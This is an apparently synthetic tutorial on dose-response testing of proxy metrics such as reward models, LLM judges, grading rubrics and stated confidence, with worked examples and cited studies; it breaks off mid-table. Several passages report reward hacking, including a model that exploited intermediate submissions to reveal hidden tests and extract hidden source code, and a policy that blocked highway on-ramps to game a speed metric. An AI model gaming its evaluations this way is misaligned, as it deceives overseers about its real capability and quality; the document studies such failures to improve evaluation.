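# Dose-response tests for checking that a proxy metric tracks real quality

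## What a dose-response test asks that a correlation does not

A dose-response test checks whether a score rises with the quality it is meant to measure at every level of quality. The name comes from toxicology, where investigators give increasing doses of a substance and record how strongly an organism responds to each. The method suits AI oversight because the people who run or regulate AI systems rarely measure quality directly. They rely instead on the score of a reward model (a model that predicts which answers people will prefer), one language model's rating of another's work, the total on a grading rubric, or the confidence a system states in its own answer. They use these numbers for training, filtering and comparing products. They often justify such a number by its correlation with human judgment. But a correlation summarizes a data set in one figure, which can be high even when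 the score is misleading at the quality levels where people rely on it.

### The terms

A proxy is a measurable score used in place of the quality that matters. For example, a language model's rating of a summary might stand in for the summary's accuracy. A gold measure is the best available measure of that quality and is used to test the proxy. For the summary, it might be a line-by-line check by two specialists. A proxy can be several steps removed from what people care about. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks and describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure, in which designers first turn an abstract idea such as safety into a set of prompts and then reduce the model's answers to numbers.

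Pearson's correlation, r, measures how close the points on a scatter plot lie to a straight line. It divides the covariance of score and quality by the product of their standard deviations, and it runs from −1 to 1. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it reaches 1 whenever the better of two outputs always has the higher score, even if the relation is not linear. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports both for two small language models that acted as judges, with human ratings as the gold measure. Qwen2.5-7B reached a Pearson correlation of 0.340 and a Spearman correlation of 0.303; LLaMA-3-8B reached 0.275 and 0.258. The two judges correlated better with each other (Pearson 0.531) than either did with the human raters, which is a good reason not to validate one proxy against another. LLaMA-3-8B also scored the work about 23 points higher than the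 human raters did on average. Neither correlation reflects this difference, because adding a constant to every score leaves both unchanged.

A curve is monotone if it never falls as the quantity on the horizontal axis rises, and strictly monotone if it always rises. For example, a judge's stated confidence is monotone if its more confident verdicts match human verdicts at least as often as its less confident ones. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) tests this at 20 confidence thresholds and measures the share of threshold pairs in the wrong order. A share of 0 means perfect monotonicity, and about 0.5 means random order. For the judge Qwen2.5-72B on the TL;DR data set, the share grew from 0.14 to 0.34, or from roughly 27 to 65 of the 190 pairs, as the judge chose among more candidate answers.

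Monotonicity is a fairly modest requirement, since it doesn't constrain how much the metric changes at each step. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm to users, because nobody has established how the scale relates to harm. If the score were monotone, we could conclude only that a lower score goes with no more harm on average.

A dose-response curve shows the average response at each level of a dose, which is the quantity the tester raises in steps. For example, a tester might insert zero, one, two or three factual errors into a set of essays and plot the average judge score for each number of errors. The dose in this test is the severity of the damage. In other tests it is true quality, the proxy score itself, or the amount of optimization, so a curve is hard to interpret unless the tester says which dose it uses.

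### Hill's biological gradient

The classic argument for examining the whole curve comes from the British medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill. *The Environment and Disease* (1965) set out his nine viewpoints for judging whether an association between an exposure and an illness is causal. The fifth was the "biological gradient", his term for a dose-response curve, which he illustrated with smoking. Lung cancer killed 0.07 per 1,000 non-smoking doctors a year, compared with 0.57 per 1,000 among those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 among those who smoked 15 to 24, and 2.27 among those who smoked 25 or more.

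Comparing smokers with non-smokers would also have shown a large difference in death rates. The gradient adds a test that the hypothesis could have failed. Hill wrote that if light smokers had died more often than heavy smokers, the case would have been weaker, though not necessarily destroyed, and supporting it would have required a much more complicated explanation.

He wrote that none of the nine viewpoints could give indisputable evidence for or against causation, and that none was indispensable. Both cautions apply to AI scores. A score may rise smoothly with quality because something else drives both, and a score whose curve dips somewhere may still be useful for a purpose that doesn't depend on that range.

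### Average score at each quality, average quality at each score

In Hill's case there is little doubt that smoking is the dose, because it comes before the cancer. With a proxy metric, a tester can sensibly treat either the metric or the real quality as the dose, and the choice changes what they can learn from the test.

A tester who damages good answers in graded steps and records a judge's ratings learns the average score at each level of quality, E[score | quality]. Someone deciding whether to use an answer that scored 9 needs the average quality at that score, E[quality | score]. Average score can rise with quality even when average quality does not rise with score, as a small constructed example shows.

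A hypothetical test set has 300 outputs, 100 at each of the quality levels 0 (worthless), 1 and 2. Of the worthless outputs, 90 score 1, and the other 10 exploit a flaw in the scorer and score 4. Every output of quality 1 scores 2, and every output of quality 2 scores 3.

| Quality | Scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 outputs score 1, 10 score 4 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 100 outputs score 2 | 2 |
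| 2 | 100 outputs score 3 | 3 |

The average score rises at every step. Pearson's r is about 0.80 (the covariance, 0.567, divided by the product of the standard deviations, 0.816 and 0.870), and Spearman's correlation is about 0.85. Most people would call this a good proxy, but the table can also be read the other way round.

| Score | Outputs | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 1 |
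| 3 | 100 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 |

Every output with the top score is worthless. Averaging the scores at each quality level hides this, because the ten exploits are grouped with 90 honest failures and raise the average score for worthless work only from 1 to 1.3. Averaging quality at each score puts the ten exploits in a separate row.

Exploits of this kind occur in practice. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the evaluation group METR found that the model sometimes used intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and once extracted hidden source code with information about the expected answer. METR was estimating the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model could complete half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted the exploited runs as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and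 more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The US standards agency NIST said in November 2025 that when a model solves a task in a way the evaluator did not intend, the evaluation may not measure what people think it does, whether or not the model broke a stated rule.

The two averages can also diverge through measurement error alone, without any exploit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a score M that equals true quality G plus an error ξ that is independent of quality. The average score at quality g is then g plus a constant. It rises one for one with quality, so the score would pass a test that fixes quality and averages the score. Quality among the top scorers, however, depends on how often very large errors occur. If errors follow a normal distribution, the problem is mild, because the correlation within the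 top group shrinks toward zero extremely slowly. If quality is bounded and errors follow a power law, under which huge errors are rare but not negligible, the average quality of those above a cutoff first climbs as the cutoff rises, then drops sharply and eventually returns to the level of a random pick.

Why should it fall, when the error has nothing to do with quality? Consider the outputs that clear a high cutoff m. One of quality g needed an error of at least m − g to get there, so worse outputs needed bigger errors. With power-law errors, the bigger the error an output needed, the further it tends to overshoot. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the average score of those outputs is

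m + (m − g)/(β − 2),

where β, which is above 3, sets how quickly large errors become rare. The expression decreases in g. Above the cutoff, then, the worst work has the highest scores on average.

They also derive a rough guide for thick-tailed errors. A correlation of 0.9 between score and quality would justify selecting about the top 49% of candidates, but no smaller a share. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures assume that error is independent of quality, which is often untrue of real scorers (in the ten exploits above, the error occurs only on worthless outputs). A later paper, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), formalizes the same effects without that assumption.

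### Scores as found, under optimization and after an intervention

Whichever average one plots, the data can come from three settings worth distinguishing: scores as found, scores under optimization, and scores changed by deliberate intervention.

Scores as found come from outputs that a system produces in ordinary use. A tester collects a sample, has it graded, and plots the curve. Hill's data on smokers were of this sort, as are most published correlations between judges and people. Their weakness is that the average quality at a given score depends on the mix of work in the sample. Suppose, in a variant of the example, that half of the excellent outputs also score 4. With 100 outputs at each level, 50 of the 60 top scorers are excellent. Now suppose the same scorer grades a pool with 1,000 worthless outputs and 10 excellent ones. The average score at each level of quality is unchanged,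 but 100 worthless outputs and only 5 excellent ones now score 4, so a 4 is no longer a good sign that an output is excellent.

Optimization uses the score to select outputs or train a system, which deliberately changes the mix. The simplest procedure is best-of-n, which means drawing n outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. If a system produces work in the proportions of the original 300, a single draw has an average quality of 1. As n increases, the chosen output's average score keeps rising, but its average quality peaks at 1.58 when n = 5. By n = 21 the chosen output is worse on average than a random one, and at n = 64 its average quality is 0.23, because nearly nine in ten sets of 64 draws contain at least one exploit.

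Training can go further than selection because it can produce behavior that was absent from the original sample. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) accounts for this by defining a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under some ordinary pattern of behavior. It defines reward hacking as optimizing a proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than it was under that ordinary behavior. In one example, a traffic simulator where a few automated cars influence the flow, average speed is a reasonable proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in normal human driving. A policy trained on average speed alone learned to block the highway on-ramps. Highway traffic ran freely while the cars on the ramps stood still, and the true reward (negative total commute time) fell from about −2,300 to −57,000. In all five environments tested, the correlation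 held under ordinary behavior but broke down under optimization.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give the usual explanation for language models in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Early in training, high proxy reward goes with real quality, but strong optimization moves the model toward outputs that were scarce in the evaluator's own training data, where superficial features dominate the score. Curves for reward models under optimization show where this begins. A found sample cannot show it, because it contains few or none of those outputs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate the gap between measure and goal with a simulated recommendation algorithm, judged by a measure that underestimates how readily users become addicted to what they see. The measure and the goal correlated at 0.8 across the candidate algorithms, the same figure as in the example of 300. Of 100,000 candidates,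 the one with the best measured score reached 986 on the true goal, while the best available true score was 56,539.

In an intervention, by contrast, someone changes a particular thing and observes what follows. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use this distinction to classify failures under Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Some failures can arise from selection among existing cases alone, while others arise only when someone acts on the system and so alters the causes that tied the measure to the goal. For example, a teacher who raises grades by rewriting them changes the measure without changing how much students have learned.

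*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) supposes that informative answers are both longer and better, so informativeness makes length correlate with quality. A reward model may then learn to reward length, and optimizing against it yields longer answers that are no better. Picking the longer of two answers that a model wrote without instructions about length might still tend to find the more informative one. But if the model is told to write more, the added length comes from the instruction, so it is no longer a sign of a more informative answer. A proxy can therefore work under mild selection and fail under intervention. The same problem arises in medicine with surrogate endpoints, which are measurements such as blood sugar that stand in for outcomes such as death. A drug may improve the measurement without helping the patient.

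Interventions can also change quality directly. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) rewrites answers to clearly violate the grading rubric, keeping their topic and structure, and checks whether the judge's verdict flips. It also reformats, paraphrases, lengthens and shortens answers without changing their merit, and checks whether the score stays the same. This is strong evidence of the kind Hill meant when he wrote that experiment may offer the strongest support for a causal claim. But it covers only the changes the testers thought to make, so a judge could pass every test and still have a flaw that turns up quickly in a training run.

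How much this matters depends on how people use the proxy. Someone who only wants to filter out the worst of the 300 outputs can drop everything that scores 1, which removes 90 worthless outputs and no good ones. Someone who accepts every score of 3 or more gets 110 outputs with an average quality of 1.82, which is a reasonable result. Someone who publishes only the 4s publishes nothing of value. Comparing two systems by their average scores can also mislead. A system whose outputs are all worthless, but which exploits the scorer in 60% of them, averages 2.8 and beats a system that doesn't exploit the scorer and whose outputs all have quality 1 and score 2. For which uses must a proxy rise steadily with quality, over what range of scores, and in which setting must someone show that it does?

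## Choosing the gold measure and grading the quality levels

Every version of the test needs cases whose real quality the tester already knows, at least well enough to rank them. To get these, the tester must choose a gold measure and decide whether to collect cases that already differ in quality or make worse ones by damaging good ones. Later statistical analysis can't make up for a poor choice in either decision.

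### What can serve as gold

A verifiable outcome, such as whether code passes its tests or an answer matches the key, is usually the best gold measure available. Once someone has written the check, running it takes little effort, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's taste. But these checks are narrow, so a program can pass every test and still be impossible to maintain. A model can also exploit the check itself, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Most such outcomes are all-or-nothing, so a tester who wants intermediate levels of quality has to average many attempts.

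Many tasks have no such outcome. For a travel plan or a product description, the usual gold is human judgment, which *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes as costly and slow. *Gram-MMD* (Napolitano and Nguyen, 2026) uses the RAISE data set, in which at least 23 people rated each of 600 images for realism, giving at least 13,800 ratings for one quality of one kind of output. People also disagree, and they can only rate what they notice. For example, one data set in *AutoMetrics* records whether programmers accepted a suggested code edit, which measures how good the edit looked at the time and only indirectly whether it worked.

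A stronger language model is the easiest gold measure to use, since it can grade thousands of cases overnight. But it may make the same mistakes as the proxy, and then the two will agree even when both are wrong. It also can't be assumed to agree with specialists. *LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection* (Hossain, Abdelfattah and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which language-model judges often agreed with human experts on dietetics and mental health only about 65% of the time.

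The choice of model also matters. In *Litmus*, Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2026) scored 58 answers to scientific questions with several automatic methods and compared the scores with an external answer key. In one method, the judge works from a rubric generated for each question. When they changed only the model doing the scoring, that method's Spearman correlation with the key was −0.06 with Claude, 0.56 with GPT-4o and 0.75 with GPT-5.5. A tester who used one of those models as the gold measure, with no answer key, could not have noticed the problem. For their two other test systems, both from auditing, Gupta and colleagues had no such key and took the labels from a language model. They acknowledge that those results may partly reflect agreement between related models.

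A reasonable compromise is to grade a limited number of cases with the best gold measure available, and to use a model for the rest only after checking it against those grades. One guide to how many cases to grade comes from Ryan and colleagues, who combined existing scores and model ratings into metrics that predict human judgments. On the three data sets where they varied the amount of human feedback, the metrics stopped improving after about 80 examples. But fitting a metric is easier than checking it at every level of quality, and 80 examples spread over five levels leave only 16 per level.

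### Natural differences and seeded damage

Once the gold measure is chosen, the simplest way to get a range of quality is to collect outputs that already differ. Napolitano and Nguyen did this with the 480 AI-generated images in RAISE. They sorted the images by human rating, split them into 24 groups of 20, and checked whether each metric gave better scores to the more realistic groups. CMMD, an existing metric that compares a set of images with real photographs using a network trained to match images to captions, did so up to a rating of about 60 out of 100. Above 60, the range that matters for comparing good image generators, it no longer separated the groups, and its scores even tended to get slightly worse as the ratings rose.

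A natural sample has the great advantage of containing real failures. But every case needs a gold grade, very good and very bad cases may be rare, and quality usually correlates with something else, such as length, which the metric may be measuring instead.

The alternative is a quality ladder, a set of outputs or systems whose order of quality the tester knows in advance. Testers usually build one by damaging good outputs in graded steps. Each original serves as its own control, because the topic and author stay the same while the damage changes. Testers can also degrade a whole system, such as an agent, and score its outputs. Either way, the order comes from how the ladder was built, so the tester doesn't need a gold grade for every case.

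A serious weakness of seeded damage is that a metric can detect it without tracking the differences that occur naturally. With Claude as the judge, the method that correlated at −0.06 with the answer key was among the best at detecting damage. Its sensitivity was 0.95 out of 1 when Gupta and colleagues corrupted ten outputs in five cumulative steps. The confidence interval around the −0.06 runs from −0.12 to −0.04, which is very narrow for 58 answers. The most likely explanation is that the judge gave nearly all of the undamaged answers the same score, which would also explain the low correlation. It could probably tell a badly damaged answer from an intact one, but not a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. A metric that passes a damage ladder therefore still needs a test on natural cases, although failing the ladder is already evidence against it.

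### A worked case: damaging rubrics

The most detailed example concerns grading rubrics, the lists of weighted criteria that people and models use to score AI output. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether numbers computed from a rubric's text and weights track the rubric's quality. These numbers, which they call signals, are the proxies, and the dose is how badly the rubric is damaged.

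They took 60 rubrics written by human experts, half from GDPval (a benchmark of professional tasks) and half from Terminal-Bench (a benchmark of command-line tasks), and damaged them in eight ways. They deleted criteria, duplicated them, merged pairs into one, or had a model rewrite them to be vague, uncheckable, needlessly strict, off-target or hackable. A hackable criterion rewards something easy to inflate, such as listing ten advantages regardless of relevance. For each kind of damage, they altered half of the criteria in all 60 rubrics, then a quarter and three quarters of the criteria in a subset of 15. This produced 720 corrupted rubrics (480 from the full set and 240 from the subset), each with its clean original as a control. Sonnet 4.6 did the damage and GPT-5.5 scored the results, so the same model did not do both.

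One of the signals is the content validity ratio, which comes from personnel psychology. A panel of N judges votes on whether each criterion is essential to the task. If n of them say yes, the ratio is

(n − N/2) / (N/2),

which runs from −1 (nobody) to 1 (everybody). With four votes out of five it is (4 − 2.5)/2.5 = 0.6. Averaging over the criteria gives a figure for the whole rubric.

This average fell steadily as Aich and colleagues made more of a rubric hackable. The slope was −1.55 per unit of corruption, so making another quarter of the criteria hackable lowered the average by about 0.39. The slope was −1.35 for needlessly strict criteria and −1.10 for off-target ones. At the middle level, the drop also appeared when three models from other families replaced GPT-5.5 as the scorer.

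Aich and colleagues call content validity a "dosimeter" for this sort of damage because the size of the drop indicates how much of the rubric has gone bad. The estimate is rough because it depends on the type of damage and the benchmark. Taking the slopes at face value, a drop of 0.8 would mean that about 52% of the criteria had become hackable, or 59% needlessly strict, or 73% off-target. For hackable criteria alone, the slope was −1.83 on GDPval and −1.21 on Terminal-Bench, so the same drop could mean 44% or 66%. Someone with an unfamiliar rubric also has no clean original from which to measure a drop.

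The gold measure is also open to question because the "expert panel" that votes on the criteria consists of five GPT-5.5 personas, such as a medical director and a documentation auditor for an ambulance task. This hardly affects the finding that content validity falls with seeded damage, since the damage is known by construction. It matters more for another headline result in the paper, that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics put more weight on the less essential criteria. That result shows only that human experts and GPT-5.5 personas disagree about which criteria matter, and a panel of real specialists would have to settle who is right.

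A different signal, weighted relevance, moved in the wrong direction. It is the average of how much each criterion bears on the task's objectives. Merging two criteria makes a rubric worse, because a grader can no longer give credit for meeting only one of them. Yet weighted relevance rose by 0.159 per unit of corruption as Aich and colleagues merged more criteria.

Suppose a task has two equally important objectives, and a rubric has one criterion for each. Each criterion is fully relevant to one objective and irrelevant to the other, so each scores 0.5, and the rubric's average relevance is also 0.5. If the two criteria are merged, the resulting criterion is relevant to both objectives and scores 1. The rubric's average has doubled although its requirements are the same. If a developer used average relevance as a reward for a model that writes rubrics, the model would probably learn to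 write a few long compound criteria. Aich and colleagues recommend always reporting the number of criteria alongside average relevance.

### Signals that grade severity and signals that only detect it

A signal measures the severity of damage if it keeps changing as the damage grows, but only detects its presence if it changes just once, when damage first appears. A tester can't distinguish these two kinds of signal by comparing clean cases with cases damaged at a single level.

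Aich and colleagues show the difference in a further experiment, separate from the 720, in which they changed only the criteria's weights and not their wording. In 35 rubrics, they shifted weight from the core criteria (those that most of the panel called essential) to the others, at three levels. They then tracked three signals. Ordering calibration is the Spearman correlation between the criteria's weights and their content validity ratios, so it is positive when heavier criteria tend to be more essential. Core weight share is the fraction of the total weight that the core criteria hold. Failure score retention is the largest fraction of the score that a response can keep after failing one core criterion and meeting all the others. Failure score retention rose at every level, from 0.956 to 0.996, and the other two signals show the contrast more clearly.

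| | Clean | 25% requested | 50% requested | 75% requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering calibration | 0.189 | −0.522 | −0.562 | −0.562 |
| Core weight share | 0.717 | 0.471 | 0.246 | 0.083 |
| Weight actually moved | 0 | 0.246 | 0.471 | 0.634 |

(The last row is the fall in core weight share from the clean rubrics.)

Ordering calibration drops sharply at the first level of damage and then barely moves, because it depends only on ranks. The procedure shrinks all the core weights by the same factor and enlarges the others in proportion, so the order within each group never changes. Once every minor criterion outweighs every core one, moving more weight doesn't change the ranks. Ordering calibration is therefore good for detecting damage but poor for measuring its severity. A team that repaired a rubric from the third level of damage to the second would see no improvement in ordering calibration.

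Core weight share keeps falling, from 0.72 to 0.08, but it had to, because the damage consists of taking weight from the core criteria. The fall confirms that the code works, but it is not evidence that core weight share would track a flaw introduced in some other way. Content validity, by contrast, might not have fallen, since nothing in the rewriting procedure forced the panel to change its votes.

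Sometimes a signal's formula also explains why it is flat. The redundancy signal moved only when Aich and colleagues duplicated criteria, which makes it an excellent detector of duplication, but its slope against the amount of duplication was indistinguishable from zero. The signal averages the similarity of pairs of criteria that are already very similar, and ten near-identical pairs have about the same average as one. A count of such pairs would probably have tracked the amount of duplication better.

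### Plotting the damage that actually happened

The horizontal axis should show the damage actually done rather than the amount requested, as the last row of the table illustrates. Aich and colleagues tried to move 25 percentage points of core weight at each step, but the third step moved only about 16 because many rubrics had none left. Core weight share appears to level off when plotted against the requested amounts, but it falls in a straight line when plotted against the weight actually moved.

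Rounding causes smaller gaps between requested and realized damage. Suppose a tester wants to merge 25% of the criteria in a rubric of ten. The procedure rounds 2.5 criteria up to three, but it merges criteria in pairs, so it adds a fourth and the realized damage is 40%. Across the main experiment, the realized averages were 0.267, 0.528 and 0.766, close to the targets, but individual rubrics can be much further off.

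The problem is worse when the damage acts through another system. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a judge of drone images in which a separate model had marked the power lines. They added fog, rain, snow, shadow or sun flare to the images at three levels, ran the marking model on them, and had GPT-4o rate the result from 1 to 5. Rain lowered the average rating by 0.47, 0.58 and then 0.81 points compared with the clean images. Fog lowered it by 3.12, 3.14 and 3.12. With shadow, the drop shrank slightly, from 0.63 to 0.56, though the confidence intervals overlap.

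The flat curve for fog may mean that the judge cannot tell light fog from heavy. It may also be correct, because the marking model often missed most or all of the power lines in fog, and even the lightest level may have ruined its output. A tester could compare each marked image with the hand-drawn outlines of the lines in the original data set, measure how much worse the marking had become, and use that as the dose.

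### A control for harmless changes

A falling curve can also mislead if the metric drops whenever anyone edits the text. The matching control is to make changes that leave quality alone and check that the score stays still, which is also the idea behind the reformatting and paraphrasing tests in the Judge Reliability Harness. Ryan and colleagues give formulas for both halves. Sensitivity is the share of cases in which the damaged version scores lower than the original:

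Sensitivity = (number of cases with s_worse < s_orig) / N.

Stability is 1 minus the average size of the change when the quality should be the same:

Stability = 1 − (average of |s_orig − s_same|).

A language model created the damaged versions by proposing ways to degrade the outputs in each data set and then applying them. The harmless versions came from a fixed list of edits such as rephrasing, reordering and swapping synonyms. On three data sets, the AutoMetrics scores fell in 81.0% to 97.8% of the damaged cases, whereas a random score would fall in half. The scores were also more stable than a random baseline.

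Neither stability nor sensitivity is very informative alone. A metric that gives everything the same score is perfectly stable but has no sensitivity, while a judge that always finds fault catches every damaged case but also flags every clean one. When Aich and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.8 a mixture of clean and damaged rubrics and asked it to name the defect, if any, it recognized only 18% of the clean ones as sound.

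A poor metric can still do well on both sensitivity and stability, because sensitivity counts how often the score drops after damage, while stability measures how far it moves after a harmless edit. For example, a metric on a scale from 0 to 1 might drop by 0.01 after any damage and shift by 0.02 after any rewording. Its sensitivity would be 100% and its stability 0.98, even though changing synonyms moves the score twice as far as a real error does. It is safer to plot the effects of errors and harmless edits on the same graph. The tester applies one, two, three and more harmless edits to the same originals used for the errors, and plots the average score for each number of edits alongside the error curve. The curve for harmless edits should be flat, and the error curve should fall well below it.

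### When more damage is not less quality

Image generation has a long tradition of such tests, and they have shown that a widely used metric, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), can improve as images get worse. FID runs real and generated images through an image classifier, summarizes each set of internal features as a bell curve in many dimensions, and measures the distance between the two curves, so a lower score is better. Jeevan, Nixon and Sethi (2024), in *Normalizing Flow Based Metric for Image Generation*, mixed random noise into the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 data set, starting at 0.1%. At low levels of noise, FID gave some noisier images better scores than cleaner ones. On larger photographs of faces, it rose with noise throughout but hardly changed between 0.1% and 0.5%.

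Jeevan and colleagues were promoting a rival metric, so they had an interest in the result, but they point out that earlier work had found similar reversals. The most important detail is that the reversal occurs at low noise levels. Heavy noise gives the expected curve, so a tester who started at 5% would have passed FID. Modern generators produce images with only slight flaws, which is the range where FID was unreliable.

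Calling this an error assumes that the noisier image is worse. That is fairly safe with random noise, but in general a more severe distortion doesn't always mean a greater loss of quality. Duanmu, Wang and colleagues (2021) complain in *Quantifying Visual Image Quality* that researchers often confuse an image's quality with its similarity to the original. They show seven altered versions of one photograph, all with a mean squared error of almost exactly 300. Some are blurred or full of compression blocks, but one that differs only in its stretched contrast looks fine. Viewers sometimes prefer a photograph with stronger contrast or color to the untouched one, and quality levels based on distance from the original would then be in the wrong order.

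Damaging a text also doesn't always lower its quality. Deleting every fifth sentence from a rambling answer may improve it, and deleting a criterion from a rubric does no harm if another criterion already covers the same point. The undamaged version is also only assumed to belong at the top quality level. Aich and colleagues use "clean" to mean "as the experts wrote it", but by their own measure some of those rubrics already had their weights the wrong way round.

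So people need to check the ladder before anyone uses it to judge a metric. The easiest method is to show raters pairs from neighboring levels, without saying which is which, and ask which is better. With 30 independent pairs per step, raters who were only guessing would pick the less damaged version 20 or more times in about 5% of tests, so 20 is a sensible minimum. If raters can't see a difference between two levels, the tester should merge them or move them further apart. If raters prefer the more damaged version, that kind of damage doesn't belong in the ladder. Some collections already come with human ratings. KADID-10k contains versions of 81 photographs with 25 distortions at five levels each, and people have rated all 10,125 distorted images. Napolitano and Nguyen sorted these images by their ratings and ignored the nominal levels.

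### How many levels, and how far apart

Three levels are too few. If a metric were unrelated to the damage, its averages at three levels would still fall in perfect order one time in six. With five levels, the chance is one in 120. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion E2 — Graded Response*, a standard for experiments that alter the internals of a model, calls for at least seven strengths and for researchers to identify where the effect begins and where it levels off. Seven is a good target for seeded damage as well, because extra levels are easy to generate automatically and a curve with only three points can't show where a plateau starts.

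The levels have to differ from one another, which is easy to get wrong when software generates them. Napolitano and Nguyen used 20 distortions at ten levels each to choose the settings of their metric. Their appendix shows that pixelation had a strength of 2 at the first five levels and 3 at the other five, so it had only two distinct levels. Lens blur and motion blur had the same problem. Their brightness series has ten distinct settings, from 0.960 to 0.945, but an unaltered image is at 1.000, so most of the change happens before the first level. Tests like these give little information about how a metric responds to small amounts of damage.

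A pilot on a few cases, with damage ranging from barely noticeable to ruinous, helps show where the score starts to move and where it stops. Most of the levels should then go between those points, with extra ones near the undamaged end if the metric's users mainly compare good outputs. The levels might be 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5% for noise in an image, or 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12 for factual errors in an essay. Each level should also contain all the damage from the one before, as in the cumulative steps that Gupta and colleagues used. Otherwise an essay may get one disastrous error at the first level and two trivial ones at the second, which would put its levels in the wrong order.

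Finally, a ladder used to design a metric can't also be used to test it. Napolitano and Nguyen compared 780 versions of their metric and kept three from among those whose scores rose most consistently with damage. The best of 780 versions will do well on that ladder partly by luck, so they then had to test those three on images that people had rated.

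## Plotting quality against the score in bins

A tester who has a few hundred outputs with both a score and a gold grade can easily estimate E[quality | score], the average quality at each score. The tester sorts the outputs by score, divides them into bins of similar scores, averages the gold grades in each bin, and plots the averages against the scores. Weather forecasters have checked their forecasts this way for over a century and have already found most of the method's pitfalls.

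### Calibration and the reliability diagram

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply. Of all the days with a 70% forecast of rain, about 70% should be wet. In symbols, where Y = 1 means that the event happened,

P(Y = 1 | score = s) = s for every s.

The same idea works for graded quality, where a score is calibrated if E[quality | score = s] = s, as van der Laan and Alaa (2025) explain in *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction*.

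A reliability diagram plots how often something proves true against the score or probability given to it, and perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces early figures of this kind, which Hallenbeck published in 1920 for 123 rain forecasts. It rained after 18% of the forecasts between 10 and 19%, 33% of those between 30 and 39%, 53% of those between 40 and 49%, and 86% of those between 70 and 79%. The curve never falls, although most forecasts were a little too low. The two highest bins held one forecast each, and it rained both times. If the day with a forecast in the 80s had stayed dry, the curve would have dropped from 86% to 0 and then jumped to 100%.

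Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |q_b − s_b|.

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b, N is the total number of cases, q_b is the share of cases in the bin that proved true, and s_b is the bin's average score. Maximum calibration error is the largest gap between q_b and s_b in any bin.

### A calibrated score and a rising score

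A dose-response test checks whether the curve rises, wherever it lies relative to the diagonal. Suppose a monitor gives five equal groups of AI actions suspicion scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16% of the actions in these groups turn out to be harmful. The ECE is 0.438, which is very poor. But the curve rises at every step, so a team that can review only a fifth of the actions should still start with the highest scores.

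A small ECE doesn't guarantee a rising curve, although exact calibration would, because the diagonal itself rises. For example, a set of 1,000 answers might include 980 that have confidence scores up to 0.85 and are perfectly calibrated. The other 20 have an average confidence of 0.95, but only 60% of them are right. The ECE is (20/1,000) × 0.35 = 0.007, which almost anyone would call excellent, yet accuracy drops from 85% to 60% where confidence is highest. Maximum calibration error would pick up the gap of 0.35, but it measures distance from the diagonal, not the curve's direction. It is even larger, at 0.74, for the harmless monitor curve above.

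A score that hardly varies doesn't produce a useful curve. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that a small on-device language model's stated confidence averaged 98.8% on factual questions and hardly varied. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one was 0.471, slightly worse than a coin toss. The expected calibration error (ECE) is then little more than the gap between 99% and the model's accuracy. If a developer replaced every stated confidence with that accuracy, the ECE would fall to about zero, but the confidence would still be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

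*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) treats the size of scores and their ordering as separate questions for this reason. For many proxies, an evaluator can at first check only the ordering. A reward model's raw score might be −3 or 12, so it can't be compared with a diagonal until someone maps it onto the gold measure's scale.

ECE is also hard to estimate from small samples. Noise moves points off the diagonal in both directions, but the absolute values in the formula stop these errors from canceling. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022) simulated a perfectly calibrated model with 200 cases and 15 bins and found an ECE well above zero. In another simulation, detecting a miscalibration of 2% took more than 10,000 cases, and fewer than 500 cases were enough to reliably detect only errors above 10%.

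### A reliability diagram for stated confidence

Most papers print reliability diagrams without the numbers behind them. A useful exception is *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* by Nel (2025), which tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. All the questions resolved after October 1, 2025, so the models could not have learned the outcomes in training. Each model answered yes or no and gave a probability, from 0 to 100, that the outcome would be "yes". These are the results for Claude Opus 4.5, the best calibrated of the five:

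| Stated probability | Questions | Average stated | Resolved "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 36 | 5.4% | 19.4% |
| 10–20% | 32 | 15.1% | 18.8% |
| 20–30% | 42 | 24.8% | 33.3% |
| 30–40% | 31 | 35.9% | 35.5% |
| 40–50% | 36 | 43.9% | 33.3% |
| 50–60% | 34 | 56.6% | 35.3% |
| 60–70% | 29 | 64.1% | 72.4% |
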